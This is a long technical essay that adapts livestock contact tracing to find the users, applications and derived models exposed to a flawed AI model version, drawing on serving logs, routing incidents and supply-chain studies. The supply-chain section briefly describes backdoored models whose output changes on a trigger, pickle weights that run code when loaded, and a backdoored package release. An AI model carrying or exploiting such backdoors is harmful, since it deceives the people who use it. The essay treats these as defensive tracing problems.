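One pass is enough because the scan processes links in the order they happened. By the time it reaches a link on a time-respecting path from V, it has already given the node at the start of that link an exposure time, so the exposure carries through to the end of the path. The scan never marks a node that V could not reach, since it changes T(v) only when a link leaves an already exposed node. Apart from the sorting, the running time grows in proportion to the number of nodes and links. If the program also stores which link set each T, the provider can show a customer the route by which the flaw arrived.

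If a log records only dates, the scan may process a link out of an application before a link into it from the same day, and so miss an exposure. *Disease spread through animal movements* recommends "prudent contact tracing" in such cases, which lets a trace follow several links within one day. For the German pig trade, this sometimes added many contacts to the trace of a single farm but made little difference across the whole network. A customer who knows only that `chat-latest` changed on November 24 should treat all requests from that day as possible exposures to either version.

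Missing links are harder to deal with. Italian law gives farmers seven days to register an animal movement, and Candeloro and colleagues report that registration often takes longer, so a trace of recent movements may be incomplete. A provider can see the requests it receives immediately but may hear about a customer's application or derived model weeks later, if at all, so it would have to repeat the scan as new records arrive.

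To trace backward, the program scans the links from latest to earliest and follows each one in reverse. For each node, it records the latest time something could have left that node and still reached the complaint.

### A worked example

Suppose a provider serves version V from March 1 to March 5 and then rolls it back. Five companies have some connection to the provider:

- Company A has a product that uses the provider's current model, and it calls V on March 2.
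- Company B has pinned the older version and sends it requests throughout, including on March 3.
- Company C fine-tunes V on March 4 and uses the resulting model to serve company D on March 10.
- Company E used A's product on February 28 and never again.

The scan begins with T(V) set to March 1 and no exposure time for anyone else.

| Date | Link | Was the starting node already exposed? | Result |
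|---|---|---|---|
| February 28 | A's product → E | No | E is not exposed |
| March 2 | V → A | Yes, since March 1 | A is exposed |
| March 3 | Older version → B | No | B is not exposed |
| March 4 | V → C's model | Yes, since March 1 | C and its model are exposed |
| March 10 | C's model → D | Yes, since March 4 | D is exposed |

A, C and D are exposed, and B and E are not. A map of business links without versions or dates would flag all five, because B buys from the provider and E buys from A. The map needs versions to rule out B and dates to rule out E.

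D was exposed five days after the rollback, so the search has to continue past the exposure window, even though the window limits which links can leave V. If the provider had looked only at events from March 1 to March 5, it would have missed D.

Stored outputs can also extend the list. Suppose A's product used V to write a market report on March 2, and E opened that report on March 12. A "reused" link would run from the report to E, so E would be exposed even though it had not used the product itself since February.

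### What replaces the disease assumptions

The links in an exposure graph run one way, whereas most epidemic models assume that a contact can carry infection in either direction. A user's question reaches the provider but normally doesn't affect anyone else's answers. The main exception is training. Cesarano and Monperrus describe how companies record requests and answers from running systems and use some of them to train later models. In the graph, this is a "reused" link from a stored output to a new version.

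Every epidemic model depends on onward infection, but an exposure graph must show each link through which a flaw spreads. Flaws do sometimes pass from one system to another. If users pass nothing on, the formula from Allard and colleagues implies that R is zero, so R has no role in the analysis. Forward tracing becomes a reachability query, which returns a list of nodes rather than a growth rate.

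According to the German pig study, following every time-respecting path is equivalent to simulating a disease that always spreads at every contact and from which nobody recovers. For a real disease, the list is an upper limit, since some farms on it will have escaped infection. Nöremark and Widgren chose the term "contact chain" over the older "infection chain" because their measure shows contacts and "not confirmed spread of infection". For a model, everyone on a correct list was exposed, but the list does not show which of them the flaw affected.

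Without onward spread, tracing has no threshold to reach, such as bringing R below 1. If the damage is similar for every user, a provider that finds 40% of its exposed users and repairs the damage for them has achieved about 40% of what was possible. Missing one more user leaves only that user's damage unrepaired, but missing an intermediary, such as a company with 50 exposed customers, may mean missing all of its customers too.

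Incubation matters in livestock tracing mainly because it helps date the infection. Investigators count back from the first symptoms to estimate when the disease could have entered the herd, and they exclude animals that left before then. A provider usually has deployment records showing when a version entered and left service, so it needs an estimate only when nobody knows when the flaw began. A faulty answer is faulty immediately. The closest equivalent to a latent period is the time between making a derived model and putting it to use, such as the six days before C's model reached D.

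Because people and animals recover, disease tracers can ignore old contacts. T-Racing lets users limit a search by the number of days and the number of steps from the starting farm, depending on the disease. When a provider fixes a hosted model or rolls it back, the flaw is removed for all its users, but it remains in stored outputs and derived models. A wrong figure in a saved report is still wrong a year later, so the search from that report should continue until someone corrects it, deletes it or stops using it.

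Some cases fall in between, such as an application that reuses stored answers for an hour before requesting new ones. *Minimum-Cost Temporal Walks under Waiting-Time Constraints in Linear Time* (2022) gives a fast algorithm for finding which nodes in a network can be reached when whatever is spreading can stay at a node only for a limited time. The algorithm tracks every link by which the flaw could have arrived, because the earliest arrival may have expired while a later one is still active.

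Pinning a model version works partly like immunity. B was safe from V because it had pinned the older version. But a pin doesn't protect against changes to the surrounding software, which Anthropic calls the most likely cause when a previously stable model ID starts behaving differently. Pinning can also prolong exposure, because a customer who has pinned the flawed version will stay on it after the provider points the alias elsewhere, until the provider repairs or retires that version.

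A customer who has received hundreds of faulty answers from one version can still receive more from the next, whereas Allard and colleagues assume that nobody catches the disease twice. The graph should therefore count the flawed answers each account received, as a record of the dose, and include the date of the first.

Companies that pass a model's answers to large numbers of customers are the counterparts of superspreaders. Epidemiologists often discover superspreaders only by tracing backward from their contacts, but a provider can rank its business customers by volume before anything goes wrong. In the pig trade, removing about 100 of the most central premises would halve the largest group of premises that can all reach one another, and achieving the same result with randomly chosen premises would require removing about 30,000. That ratio is unlikely to hold for models, because it depends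 on premises trading in loops, and exposure graphs rarely contain loops. If a few companies serve most of the end users, contacting those companies first is still the quickest way to reach people.

### From prevention to repair

Candeloro and colleagues describe the purpose of contact tracing as breaking the chain of transmission to prevent new cases. Once a provider has rolled back a hosted model version, it produces no more answers, and most of the exposure it could cause has already happened. Tracing is then mainly useful for repair (redoing the work, correcting records or retraining a derived model) and for telling people what they received so that they can check it themselves. OpenAI's advice after the September image bug gave customers notice but left the repair to them.

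The change of purpose also changes whom to contact first. A health department short of staff should start with contacts who could infect many others, and someone who lives alone and meets nobody can wait. After a rollback, priority depends on how much harm the flaw may have done and whether anyone can still undo it. A patient who got a wrong drug dose from a chatbot should be notified before the thousands of people who used the same model to write birthday messages, even though the patient won't pass the error on to anyone.

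Delay can also mean missing the chance to correct a faulty answer before someone acts on it, for instance before a firm pays a misread invoice or a doctor relies on a wrong summary. The answer can still be worth tracing for years, unlike a contact who has stopped being infectious.

Prevention still matters where a derived model remains in use. In the March example, the provider had five days to reach C between the rollback on March 5 and March 10, when C's model served D. If the provider hosted C's model, it could have suspended the model. If C ran the model on its own machines, the provider could only have asked C to stop.

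Downloaded weights are the main exception to the change of purpose. Removing a model from a download page stops new downloads but does not affect existing copies. People can keep using those copies to serve flawed answers and build derived models, so finding the people who run them prevents further exposure, much as finding an infectious person does.

A case from 2023 shows how difficult this can be, although the flaw was in a dataset rather than a model. The Stanford Internet Observatory found 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. It recommended that developers retire the models trained on the dataset and stop distributing them where feasible. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, nobody could list all those models, because no software connected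 the dataset to what people had made from it.

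## Finding exposed users within one provider's service

Exposure should be easiest to trace inside a hosted service, because every request passes through the provider's own systems. This part of the search follows the "served" links in the exposure graph from a model version to a request and then to an account. Each step also involves a particular server and usually a session (one continuous conversation or task), and a provider that didn't record these details at the time may be unable to reconstruct them.

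### From version to account

A provider runs a popular model on many servers, which do not always run the same version. *DLB* (Balseiro, Wydrowski and colleagues, 2026) describes the system Google uses to distribute requests for thousands of models, including Gemini. One router chooses a cell, which is a group of servers in one location, and a second router chooses a server within it. Both choices depend on how busy the machines are at that moment. Nobody could work out a month later which server handled a given request, so the system has to record the server at the time.

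Other services assign servers by a fixed rule. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) describes a clinical conversation service that calculates the server from the call's identifier, so every turn of a call goes to the same server. An engineer who knew the identifier could repeat the calculation without a log of individual requests. But the service checks its servers every five seconds and drops any that are failing, so the engineer would also need a history of which servers were in use.

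No provider appears to have published a list of what to log for tracing exposure, so the list below is a proposal based on the definition of a model version and the links a trace has to follow.

| Step | What to record | What the record settles |
|---|---|---|
| Version to server | The weights, system prompt, settings and serving software on each server, with start and end times | Which servers ran the flawed version, and when |
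| Server to request | Request identifier, server identifier, start and completion times | Which answers came from those servers |
| Request to session | Session identifier, place of the request in the session, client version | Which conversations contain a faulty answer |
| Session to account | Account identifier, and the product or cloud platform used | Who received the answers, and how many |

Suppose engineers discover that twelve servers ran a faulty build from Monday to Wednesday. They look up the requests those servers answered in that period, group them by session and account, and count the faulty answers each account received, which is its dose. If the provider did not log which server answered each request, every account that used the model on those three days is a possible contact.

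Logs with most of these fields already exist. Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (*A Year in LLM Serving*, 2026) published a year of records from one hosting platform, covering 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users. Each record links a request to a model, an anonymized user and the serving instance (the running copy of the model) that answered it, with start and completion times. Anyone with these records could find a faulty instance's users in a single search. The paper's list of fields does not include a session identifier, the system prompt or the version of the serving software. If the platform separately recorded what each instance was running, investigators could use the instance identifier to look up the software version.

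Cesarano and Monperrus propose the more direct method of tagging every response with what produced it: the weights, the prompt template, the settings for choosing words, the safety filters, and the version of any document index the model consulted. A provider could then search for the flawed version itself and skip the server step. The tags must be detailed enough to show whether a component has changed, and must add little enough overhead to be attached to every response. In April 2026, they judged that mainstream serving software did not offer such tags.

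The provider also has to keep the records long enough. Anthropic's routing error began on August 5, 2025, and the company opened its investigation in late August, so a provider that deleted routing logs after two weeks would already have lost the records of the first exposures. Privacy is less of an obstacle to finding exposed users than to finding the cause. Anthropic restricts its engineers' access to conversations, which made the bugs harder to reproduce, but nothing in the table above requires reading what a user wrote.

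### Counting by request and by user

The August 2025 routing error at first misdirected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic balanced load between servers raised the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31.

Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4, and by September 16 it had reached the company's own platforms and Google's Vertex AI. The rollout to Amazon Bedrock was still in progress when Anthropic published its account. Exposure therefore ended on different dates on different platforms, which also had very different misrouting rates.

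About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. That was nearly twice the share of requests misrouted in the worst hour and almost forty times the share at the start. The size of this gap depends on how many requests each user sends and how the router assigns them. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that once a wrong server had answered a request, the follow-ups were likely to go to it as well.

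Stickiness saves computation because a server keeps its intermediate results from earlier in a conversation and can answer the next message faster without processing everything again. However, Nixon and colleagues note that keeping related requests together leaves some servers busier than others. Providers therefore differ in how strictly they apply stickiness.

The following numbers are illustrative and are not Anthropic's calculation. Suppose every user makes 50 requests and 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers. If the router chooses a server separately for each request, the chance that all 50 go to the right servers is 0.992^50, or about 67%, so about 33% of users are exposed. Now suppose the same 50 requests fall into five sessions of ten, and each session stays on one server. The router makes only five choices, and the chance of exposure is 1 − 0.992^5, or about 4%. But an exposed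 user receives about ten faulty answers, because every request in the session goes to the wrong server. The router could also assign each account to one server for the entire period.

| How the router chooses | Choices per user | Users exposed | Average faulty answers per exposed user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately for each request | 50 | 33% | 1.2 |
| Once per session | 5 | 4% | 10 |
| Once per account | 1 | 0.8% | 50 |

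In every row, 1,000 users receive about 400 faulty answers in total. The share of users exposed is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the share of routing choices that are wrong and k is the number of choices per user. Stickier routing lowers k and concentrates the same number of faulty answers on fewer people. Counting only exposed users would make the third row look like the mildest incident, although each exposed user in that row received only faulty answers.

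The formula also gives a rough check on the 30% figure. At a constant 0.8%, a user reaches a 30% chance of exposure after about 44 separate choices. If every request were a separate choice, regular users of a coding agent would pass that number quickly. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that Stella Laurenzo analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls, actions such as reading or editing a file. That is about 34 per session, and an agent usually sends the model another request after each one. At that rate a user would reach 44 requests in the second session, and nearly all regular users would receive a faulty answer within a month.

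The 30% figure therefore fits sticky routing better than a separate routing choice for each request. The evidence is only suggestive, because Laurenzo's files reflect unusually heavy use and Anthropic did not publish the misrouting rate for Claude Code alone. Anthropic also did not publish how many faulty answers each exposed user received, although it acknowledged that sticky routing affected some users more severely.

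Uneven use makes it even harder to convert the share of faulty requests into the share of exposed users. In the records from Nixon and colleagues, most users send relatively few requests and a small number send very many. Suppose 90% of users make 5 requests and the other 10% make 455, for an average of 50. If the router chooses separately for each request, about 4% of the light users and 97% of the heavy ones are exposed. That is 13% of all users, compared with 33% if everyone made 50 requests. A provider that knows only the share of faulty requests and the average number of requests per user could therefore be wrong by a factor of two or more, even if it knows exactly how its router works, so it has to count the exposed accounts in its logs.

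One exposed account can also represent many exposed people. Nixon and colleagues suggest that the heaviest users may be automated applications or services that forward other people's requests.

### Exposure that depends on several conditions

The three Claude Code flaws of spring 2026 did not affect the API, and by Anthropic's account, each exposed users under different conditions. A list of who used which model on which day would therefore not have been enough to identify the exposed users.

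| Flaw | Models | Dates in 2026 | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | March 4 to April 7 | The user had kept the default |
| Loss of earlier reasoning | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | March 26 to April 10 | The session had been idle for over an hour |
| Instruction to write less | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | April 16 to April 20 | None reported |

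A developer who used Opus 4.6 in Claude Code on March 30 and had set the reasoning effort to high herself was not exposed in the morning. She was exposed to the second flaw if she resumed the same session after a 90-minute lunch, but not if she started a new one. A colleague who sent requests to Opus 4.6 through the API that afternoon was not exposed. If both used the same company account, a search by account, model and date could not tell them apart.

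The second flaw was a bug in a change meant to make it cheaper to resume old sessions. Claude Code was supposed to discard the model's old reasoning once, after an hour without activity, but it did so again on every later turn, so the model gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices. The dose therefore depends on how long the user continued after the break, ranging from one affected answer for a single question to perhaps dozens for an afternoon of work.

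Anthropic released the fix for this bug in version 2.1.101 of Claude Code on April 10. If the fault was entirely in the client software, each user remained exposed until they installed the new version, so anyone who hadn't updated by April 12 was still exposed on that date. The provider would need to log the client version for every request. Logging each request's settings could also help, because the faulty client used a particular API setting to discard the old reasoning. A search for sessions that sent this setting turn after turn would find the exposed users without estimating how long they had been idle.

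The end date of the third flaw is less certain. Anthropic reports that it removed the instruction on April 20, but InfoQ reports that one Reddit user still found instructions to be brief in the system prompt after the announcement. This is a single report, and the user may have seen different wording with a similar purpose. A provider that logs a fingerprint of the system prompt with each response could settle such a dispute from its records.

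InfoQ also describes complaints that Claude Code passes some tasks to Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, more often than users expect, and that users can see this only in detailed logs. If Haiku had a flaw, some exposed users would believe they had used only Opus.

### Aliases and automatic upgrades

A provider can log which version answered a request even if the customer asked for an alias, but the customer's own logs usually contain only the requested name. On January 21, 2026, Google pointed `gemini-flash-latest` at a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, and on May 19 it moved the alias to Gemini 3.5 Flash. It released three newer Flash models between July and September, but its changelog entries for them do not mention the alias. A customer who relied on the changelog could not be sure which model had answered a request in late September.

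The version name in a request does not always identify the model that answered. Since October 8, 2026, Google has automatically sent requests for `gemini-3.7-flash` to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and requests for `gemini-3.5-flash` to Gemini 3.6 Flash. If Gemini 3.8 Flash turned out to be flawed, a customer that had requested only `gemini-3.7-flash` would find nothing by searching its logs for the new name, even if it had received thousands of answers from the new model. Google Cloud has a related problem because it lists `gemini-2.5-pro` both as an automatically updated alias and as the name of the stable version behind it.

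Microsoft lets customers choose one of three upgrade policies for each standard deployment, which is a customer's own installation of a model on Microsoft's cloud. The first upgrades the deployment to each new default version, and the second upgrades it only when its current version expires. The third never upgrades it automatically, and the deployment stops working when Microsoft retires the version. Two deployments of the same model in one company can therefore run different versions on the same day. Microsoft gives at least two weeks' notice before it changes a default, but the rollout only begins on the announced date, so that date does not show exactly when a given deployment changed. Microsoft upgrades all deployments of preview models itself.

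Customers can usually look up which model version a name currently refers to. Microsoft returns the model version of each deployment on request, and Anthropic's *Get a Model* describes an API call that converts an alias into a model ID. But a look-up in December won't necessarily show which version the name referred to in October, so a customer who wants to be able to trace exposure should save the result regularly before anything goes wrong, ideally with every batch of work.

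Release dates are less reliable than saved results for identifying exposed users. In late 2025, Anthropic told customers that it moved aliases to a new snapshot "typically within a week of the new release". If a snapshot was flawed and Anthropic replaced it after five days, some customers using the alias may never have received it. This uncertainty now affects only Anthropic's older models, because the company no longer uses such aliases for Claude 4.6 and later.

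### Testing from outside which version answered

A customer with no access to the provider's logs can still send test questions and check whether the answers fit the expected version. These tests can show that the model has changed since an earlier test, but they cannot identify which version produced an old answer unless that answer is distinctive.

The cheapest method uses log probabilities, which show how likely a model is to produce each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints, each of which is one model offered by one provider. They compared the average log probabilities from successive days and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single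 step of additional training. Checking one model every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at the prices of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model.

Few of these changes have an explanation. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two did not reply and two declined to give details. The method also needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter returned. It cannot distinguish new weights from a change in the serving software, but this matters less for tracing because either one creates a new model version.

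A later method needs only the text of the answers. When a model is set to always choose its most likely next token, most prompts produce the same first token every time. For a few prompts, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and either may appear. Even a slight change to the model tends to break the tie, so that one of the two stops appearing. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found such prompts for 78% of 131 endpoints, though for some they had to pay for extra reasoning. In a separate test, they monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed that in one of these, Together AI had begun sending requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion.

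Both methods look for a change in most or all of an endpoint's answers. A routing error that affects only a few requests is much harder to detect from outside. The daily check of tied prompts used up to 15 answers per endpoint. If each request independently had a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a set of 15 would include a misrouted answer on only about one day in nine, and a single odd answer would not meet the test's standard for a lasting change.

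*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a way to detect when an API answers some requests with a model other than the advertised one. The tester runs the advertised model locally, measures how unlikely each of the API's answers would be if that model had written it, and counts the answers that remain very unlikely after adjusting for ordinary differences in settings. In tests where a different model wrote 10% of the answers, the method detected the substitution with 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. It did much worse when the substitute was the previous release of the same model. In one such test setting, it never detected the substitution at a 10% share and detected it only 7% of the time at a 25% share.

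At 0.8%, 200 requests would include fewer than two misrouted answers on average, and about one test in five would include none. The developers did not test rates below 5%, but the method would probably have missed Anthropic's error in its first weeks. It also requires the model's weights, so an outside customer could not have used it on Claude. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes an earlier test that also needs the weights. In TokenRhythm's comparison, that test never detected a 10% substitution with 200 requests once the threshold allowed for legitimate differences between providers.

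For closed models, a customer can compare a reseller's answers with the original provider's. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that asks about obscure numerical facts that a model answers consistently, including some it consistently gets wrong. Other models tend to give different answers. The test detected all 155 substitutions the researchers tried among 16 commercial models, with no false alarms in 16 control trials. In simulations where only some requests went to a substitute, it reached a 95% detection rate when the substitute's share was as low as 15%. Testing GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67 once the questions are ready.

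The changes a customer can notice depend on the test they use. *AgentProv* (2026) identifies the model behind an agent from the tools it chooses, and it told the two models apart in all 630 pairs tested. The method works partly because small changes to the prompt rarely affect which tool a model chooses. For the same reason, it probably would not have detected the line that Anthropic added to Claude Code's system prompt in April 2026.

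Sticky routing limits all of these tests. If a provider assigns each account to one group of servers, a customer who sends 200 test requests may keep testing the same few machines. A normal result would then show little about the servers that answered other customers.

Fang and colleagues tested 28 endpoints on six reseller platforms, and 7 gave answers inconsistent with the model they advertised. Customers of such a reseller may never have received the version they paid for. A contact list based on the reseller's sales records could therefore include people who never used a flawed version and miss people who did.

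## Finding exposed companies, applications and derived models

A provider's logs identify only the account that paid for a request. If that account belongs to a company with its own product, only the company can tell which of its users read the answers, so investigators have to continue the search in the company's records. A reseller's records may lead to another company. If the model's weights were downloaded, the developer may have no record of their use. Investigators then have to rely on public evidence: code that mentions the model, software packages built from that code, applications that run it, and other models whose makers declare it as a parent.

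### Intermediaries that customers don't know about

In 2026, the security company Dragos ran an experiment that found companies handling AI requests without the customer's knowledge. HD Moore, its chief research officer, describes the experiment in a November post, *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026). Between July and November, his team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained secrets that existed nowhere else, such as a unique web link or a working key to an empty Amazon cloud account. Anyone who opened the link or tried the key must have read that prompt. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, Dragos could match each attempt to the exact prompt, model, router and privacy setting.

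*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) aimed to find leaks of private data, and notes that every company a prompt passes through can see the entire prompt and response. The results also matter for tracing exposure, because answers normally come back through the same companies.

To map the routes, Dragos included in each request a link to an image on its own server. Any system that fetched the image revealed its address and the time of the fetch. Dragos also sent slightly malformed requests to trigger errors. Each router wrapped the next system's error message in its own, so the final message showed the chain of systems. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred of them included a system it could not identify.

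One router was quietly forwarding some of its traffic to an open marketplace, where each request goes to the seller with the lowest price. Some of the sellers appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. The router's operator told Dragos that the forwarding had stopped. While it lasted, a customer could have received an answer from a stranger's computer without any way of knowing. If that computer had been running a flawed version, any contact list based on the router's advertised providers would have missed the customer.

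Dragos also found that one Chinese AI lab had opened the planted links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. The same happened when the team used American hosting companies that resell those models, which suggests that the hosts were passing requests to the lab, or at least sharing them with it. This matters for tracing because a faulty update on the lab's servers immediately reaches the customers of a host that only forwards requests, whereas a host that runs its own copy has its own exposure window.

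Attackers had broken into three hosting companies and were copying customers' requests. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, reports that none of the three knew until Dragos told them. These breaches show that a company can be honestly mistaken about who has access to its traffic. They are not evidence that anyone received output from the wrong model, because copying a request does not change the answer.

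The experiment is strong evidence that unseen intermediaries exist, since nobody is likely to use a one-off secret by accident. It is much weaker evidence of how common they are, because Dragos counted routes rather than customers' requests and chose which services to test. Some of the unidentified systems may also have been ordinary network equipment that produces no answers.

OpenRouter, which passes requests to many hosting companies, responded within days. Its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that the company removed three providers and notified all potentially affected customers. It also removed 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution, from its list of endpoints that do not retain data. The company is now checking network paths for requests that providers forward to third parties, and it plans to run tests like Dragos's continuously. Regular testing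 would help tracing because routes can change.

New intermediaries keep appearing. On November 16, OpenRouter announced that it now powers inference on Hugging Face. A developer who calls a model there may therefore depend on Hugging Face, OpenRouter and a hosting company, even if the request goes no further.

Users can be hidden too. *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region* (Markovic, 2026) describes servers that conceal the identity of people in China who use American models. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, has investigated "transfer stations", which resell access to models through stolen credentials. A transfer station can generate tens of millions of API calls a day. In some cases, attackers used a stolen key within minutes, and the charges approached a million dollars before anyone stopped them. The provider's logs would list the victim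 of the theft as the exposed customer, although nobody there had read the answers. The actual readers would be as hard to reach as patients who avoid contact tracers, and for similar reasons.

### Searching public code for a model's name

Downloaded models can often be traced through the code that loads them. Developers usually write a Hugging Face model's name in that code, and much of it is public. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, used this to trace 16,977 models that a security scanner had flagged.

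The flaws in these models were security problems. Some models could run malicious code on the user's computer when loaded, and others had a backdoor that changed their output in response to a particular trigger. The search needs only a model's name, so it would work equally well for a model that gives bad medical advice.

The list of flagged models came from Insights DB, a database run by the security company Protect AI, as of January 2026. The researchers searched GitHub, the largest public site for sharing code, for each model's exact name and downloaded every file that contained it. They then looked for software packages published from the same repositories (project folders). To find derived models, they used Hugging Face's `base_model` tags, which uploaders can add to declare what they made a model from. Finally, they searched the code of Hugging Face Spaces, which are small public web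 applications.

| Where the researchers looked | Flagged models found there | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 references in 5,040 repositories |
| Software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages from 111 repositories |
| Derived models | 136 (0.8%) | 419 models, downloaded 22,963 times in total |
| Hugging Face Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

Most of the packages were container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. A company that installs one may use a flagged model without seeing its name.

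About half of the 419 derived models came from just four parent models. An image-recognition model called YOLO11 had 100, and the next three models named in the study had 50, 32 and 24. An investigator could therefore find many of the public derived models by starting with a few parents.

### One classifier in 449 repositories

The study's main example is `lxyuan/distilbert-student`, a model that classifies the sentiment of text as positive or negative. It has more than 655,000 downloads. Its weights are stored in the pickle format, which can contain code as well as the model's numbers. The scanner flagged the file because loading it could run arbitrary code.

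Nguyen and colleagues found 594 references to the classifier in 449 repositories, about 9% of those in the study. One of these repositories is spark-nlp, a well-known language-processing library. Another is activepieces, a tool for automating office tasks, which names the classifier in its plugin for connecting to Hugging Face. The project publishes container images built from that code. A path in the exposure graph could therefore run from the classifier to activepieces, then to a container image, a company that installs the image, and the people whose messages the company sorts, though the classifier's maker has no list of any of them.

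Five repositories publish container images that include the classifier, and it appears in 82 Spaces. Some of these applications load the original file directly, so any malicious code in it could run on Hugging Face's servers.

Developers have also fine-tuned the classifier into 24 other models. Together these have 11,925 downloads, more than half of the total for all 419 derived models in the study. Only four of the 24 had moved from an older format to SafeTensors, a safer one that stores a model's numbers without executable code. Several of the 24 produced warnings when scanned, but most had not been scanned, so a model without a warning may, like an untested contact, still be affected.

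Anyone can see which file format a derived model uses, but it is much harder to tell whether the model has inherited a flaw in its parent's behavior.

### What the counts miss and what they inflate

Nguyen and colleagues describe their counts as "likely a lower bound". The search could not cover private code, where most companies keep their products. It would also miss a program that reads the model's name from a settings file outside the repository, or a copy of the model uploaded under another name.

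Derived models are probably the most undercounted, because the search found only those with a declared parent, which most models on Hugging Face lack. The study's 419 models also include only direct children of flagged models. A full trace would repeat the search for each later generation.

Other features of the method make the counts too high. The model with the most references, 976 in 350 repositories, is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for testing software. Developers mainly use it in automatic checks, so few people are likely to see its output. The method also counts references in programs that never run, and a reference in an abandoned student project counts as much as one in a product with a million users.

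To examine more closely how developers use flagged models, the researchers kept only Python files that were not tests. This left 1,156 files in 817 of the original 5,040 repositories (16%). More than 817 repositories probably use a flagged model, because the filter also removed working code in other languages.

They then examined the code that loads the models, concentrating on the most common software frameworks. They identified 554 places where a program loaded a flagged model in a way that could matter for security, and 553 of these matched the conditions for the flaw in that particular model. The researchers had already excluded code that only downloads a model or uses an unaffected loading method, so this rate does not apply to all references. The results show that at least several hundred references were in code that loads a flagged model, rather than just mentioning its name, but reading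 the code cannot establish whether anyone ran it.

A model's name also doesn't identify its version. Hugging Face advises developers to specify the exact revision they want but doesn't require it. Without a revision, the name works much like an alias. If a model's maker uploaded flawed weights in March and replaced them in April, a repository containing the name might have loaded the flawed weights, the replacement, both or neither.

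The owner of the repository may not know either. To see how programs handle flagged models, Nguyen and colleagues converted the Python files into graphs of how data moves through the code and searched them for recurring patterns. Programs often store the model's name in a variable, pass it to a download function and load whatever file comes back. None of the patterns included a check of the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. If a program recorded the hash each time it loaded a model, investigators could use it to identify the version later.

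The 5,040 repositories are therefore most useful for finding people to contact. Their owners can say whether the program ran, when it downloaded the model and who used the results, at least if they kept records.

### Why a model's family tree is hard to reconstruct

Ordinary software is much easier to trace because each package declares what it depends on, so developers can follow the dependencies automatically. Cesarano and Monperrus examined 48 open-source projects that companies commonly use to build AI systems. These projects list 4,664 direct dependencies, and tracing those packages' own dependencies to the end leads to 11,508 packages.

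No comparable list exists for the models themselves. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that existing systems for signed build records, such as SLSA and in-toto, cannot represent how people make models.

A model can have several parents, as merged and distilled models do. If its record names only one, a search starting from any of the others would miss the new model.

Training is also not exactly repeatable. Repeating a fine-tuning run with the same data normally produces slightly different weights, so a mismatch does not prove that a declared history is false. Nor can an investigator determine from the finished model's hash how its maker trained it. For a model that was only converted from one file format to another, an investigator can usually repeat the conversion and get an identical file, which confirms where the copy came from.

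Finally, the family tree crosses organizations. One group may collect the data, another train the original model, a third fine-tune it and a fourth sell access to the result. Each knows only part of the history and may have reasons not to disclose it. A company that admits to using a tainted dataset may face lawsuits or have to withdraw its product, and a company that trained on the answers of a competitor's model without permission is unlikely to list that model as a parent.

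These difficulties help explain why, as Cesarano and Monperrus point out, nobody could list all the image generators that came from LAION-5B after the abuse material was found in it. Examining a model's weights would not have settled whether it was one of them, because weights contain no readable list of training images.

Tools that already existed, such as DVC and lakeFS, could have helped. They give each state of a dataset a permanent identifier, which a developer can record when training a model. If developers had published these records, investigators could have searched them for the identifiers of the affected versions of LAION-5B. The search would still have missed any developer who kept the record private or never made one.

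### Bills of materials and signed records

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. An AI bill of materials extends the list to models and datasets. If a company had an accurate one for each product, it could find out in minutes which products contained a flawed model, instead of asking every team to search its code.

Early in 2026, attackers published a backdoored release of LiteLLM, a software package that developers use to connect their programs to AI models. A company could check its package lists for that exact release. Tools such as pip-audit and Dependabot compare such lists with databases of known security problems and warn developers automatically. Nguyen and colleagues found that no equivalent tool warns developers whose programs load a flagged model, and that no standard mechanism ties a model's name to a verified hash. They propose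 combining AI bills of materials with machine-readable records of flawed models, so that a warning about one model could spread automatically to its derived models, packages and applications.

For tracing, the company would also have to keep its old lists so it could look up what each product contained during the exposure window.

In a signed lineage record, the maker of a derived model would name its parent models, datasets and training method, attach the hash of the finished file and sign the record cryptographically. Anyone could then confirm who had signed the record and that the file had not changed since. The signature would not show that the record was true or that it listed every parent, but it would make it easier to hold the signer accountable for a false one.

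Neither kind of record is in wide use. Nguyen and colleagues judge that AI bills of materials are still at an early stage as a way to record security and origins. In their study, only 22% of the flagged models had even the simplest lineage record, Hugging Face's optional parent tag. Some of the others may be original models with no parent to declare, so it is unclear how many tags are missing.

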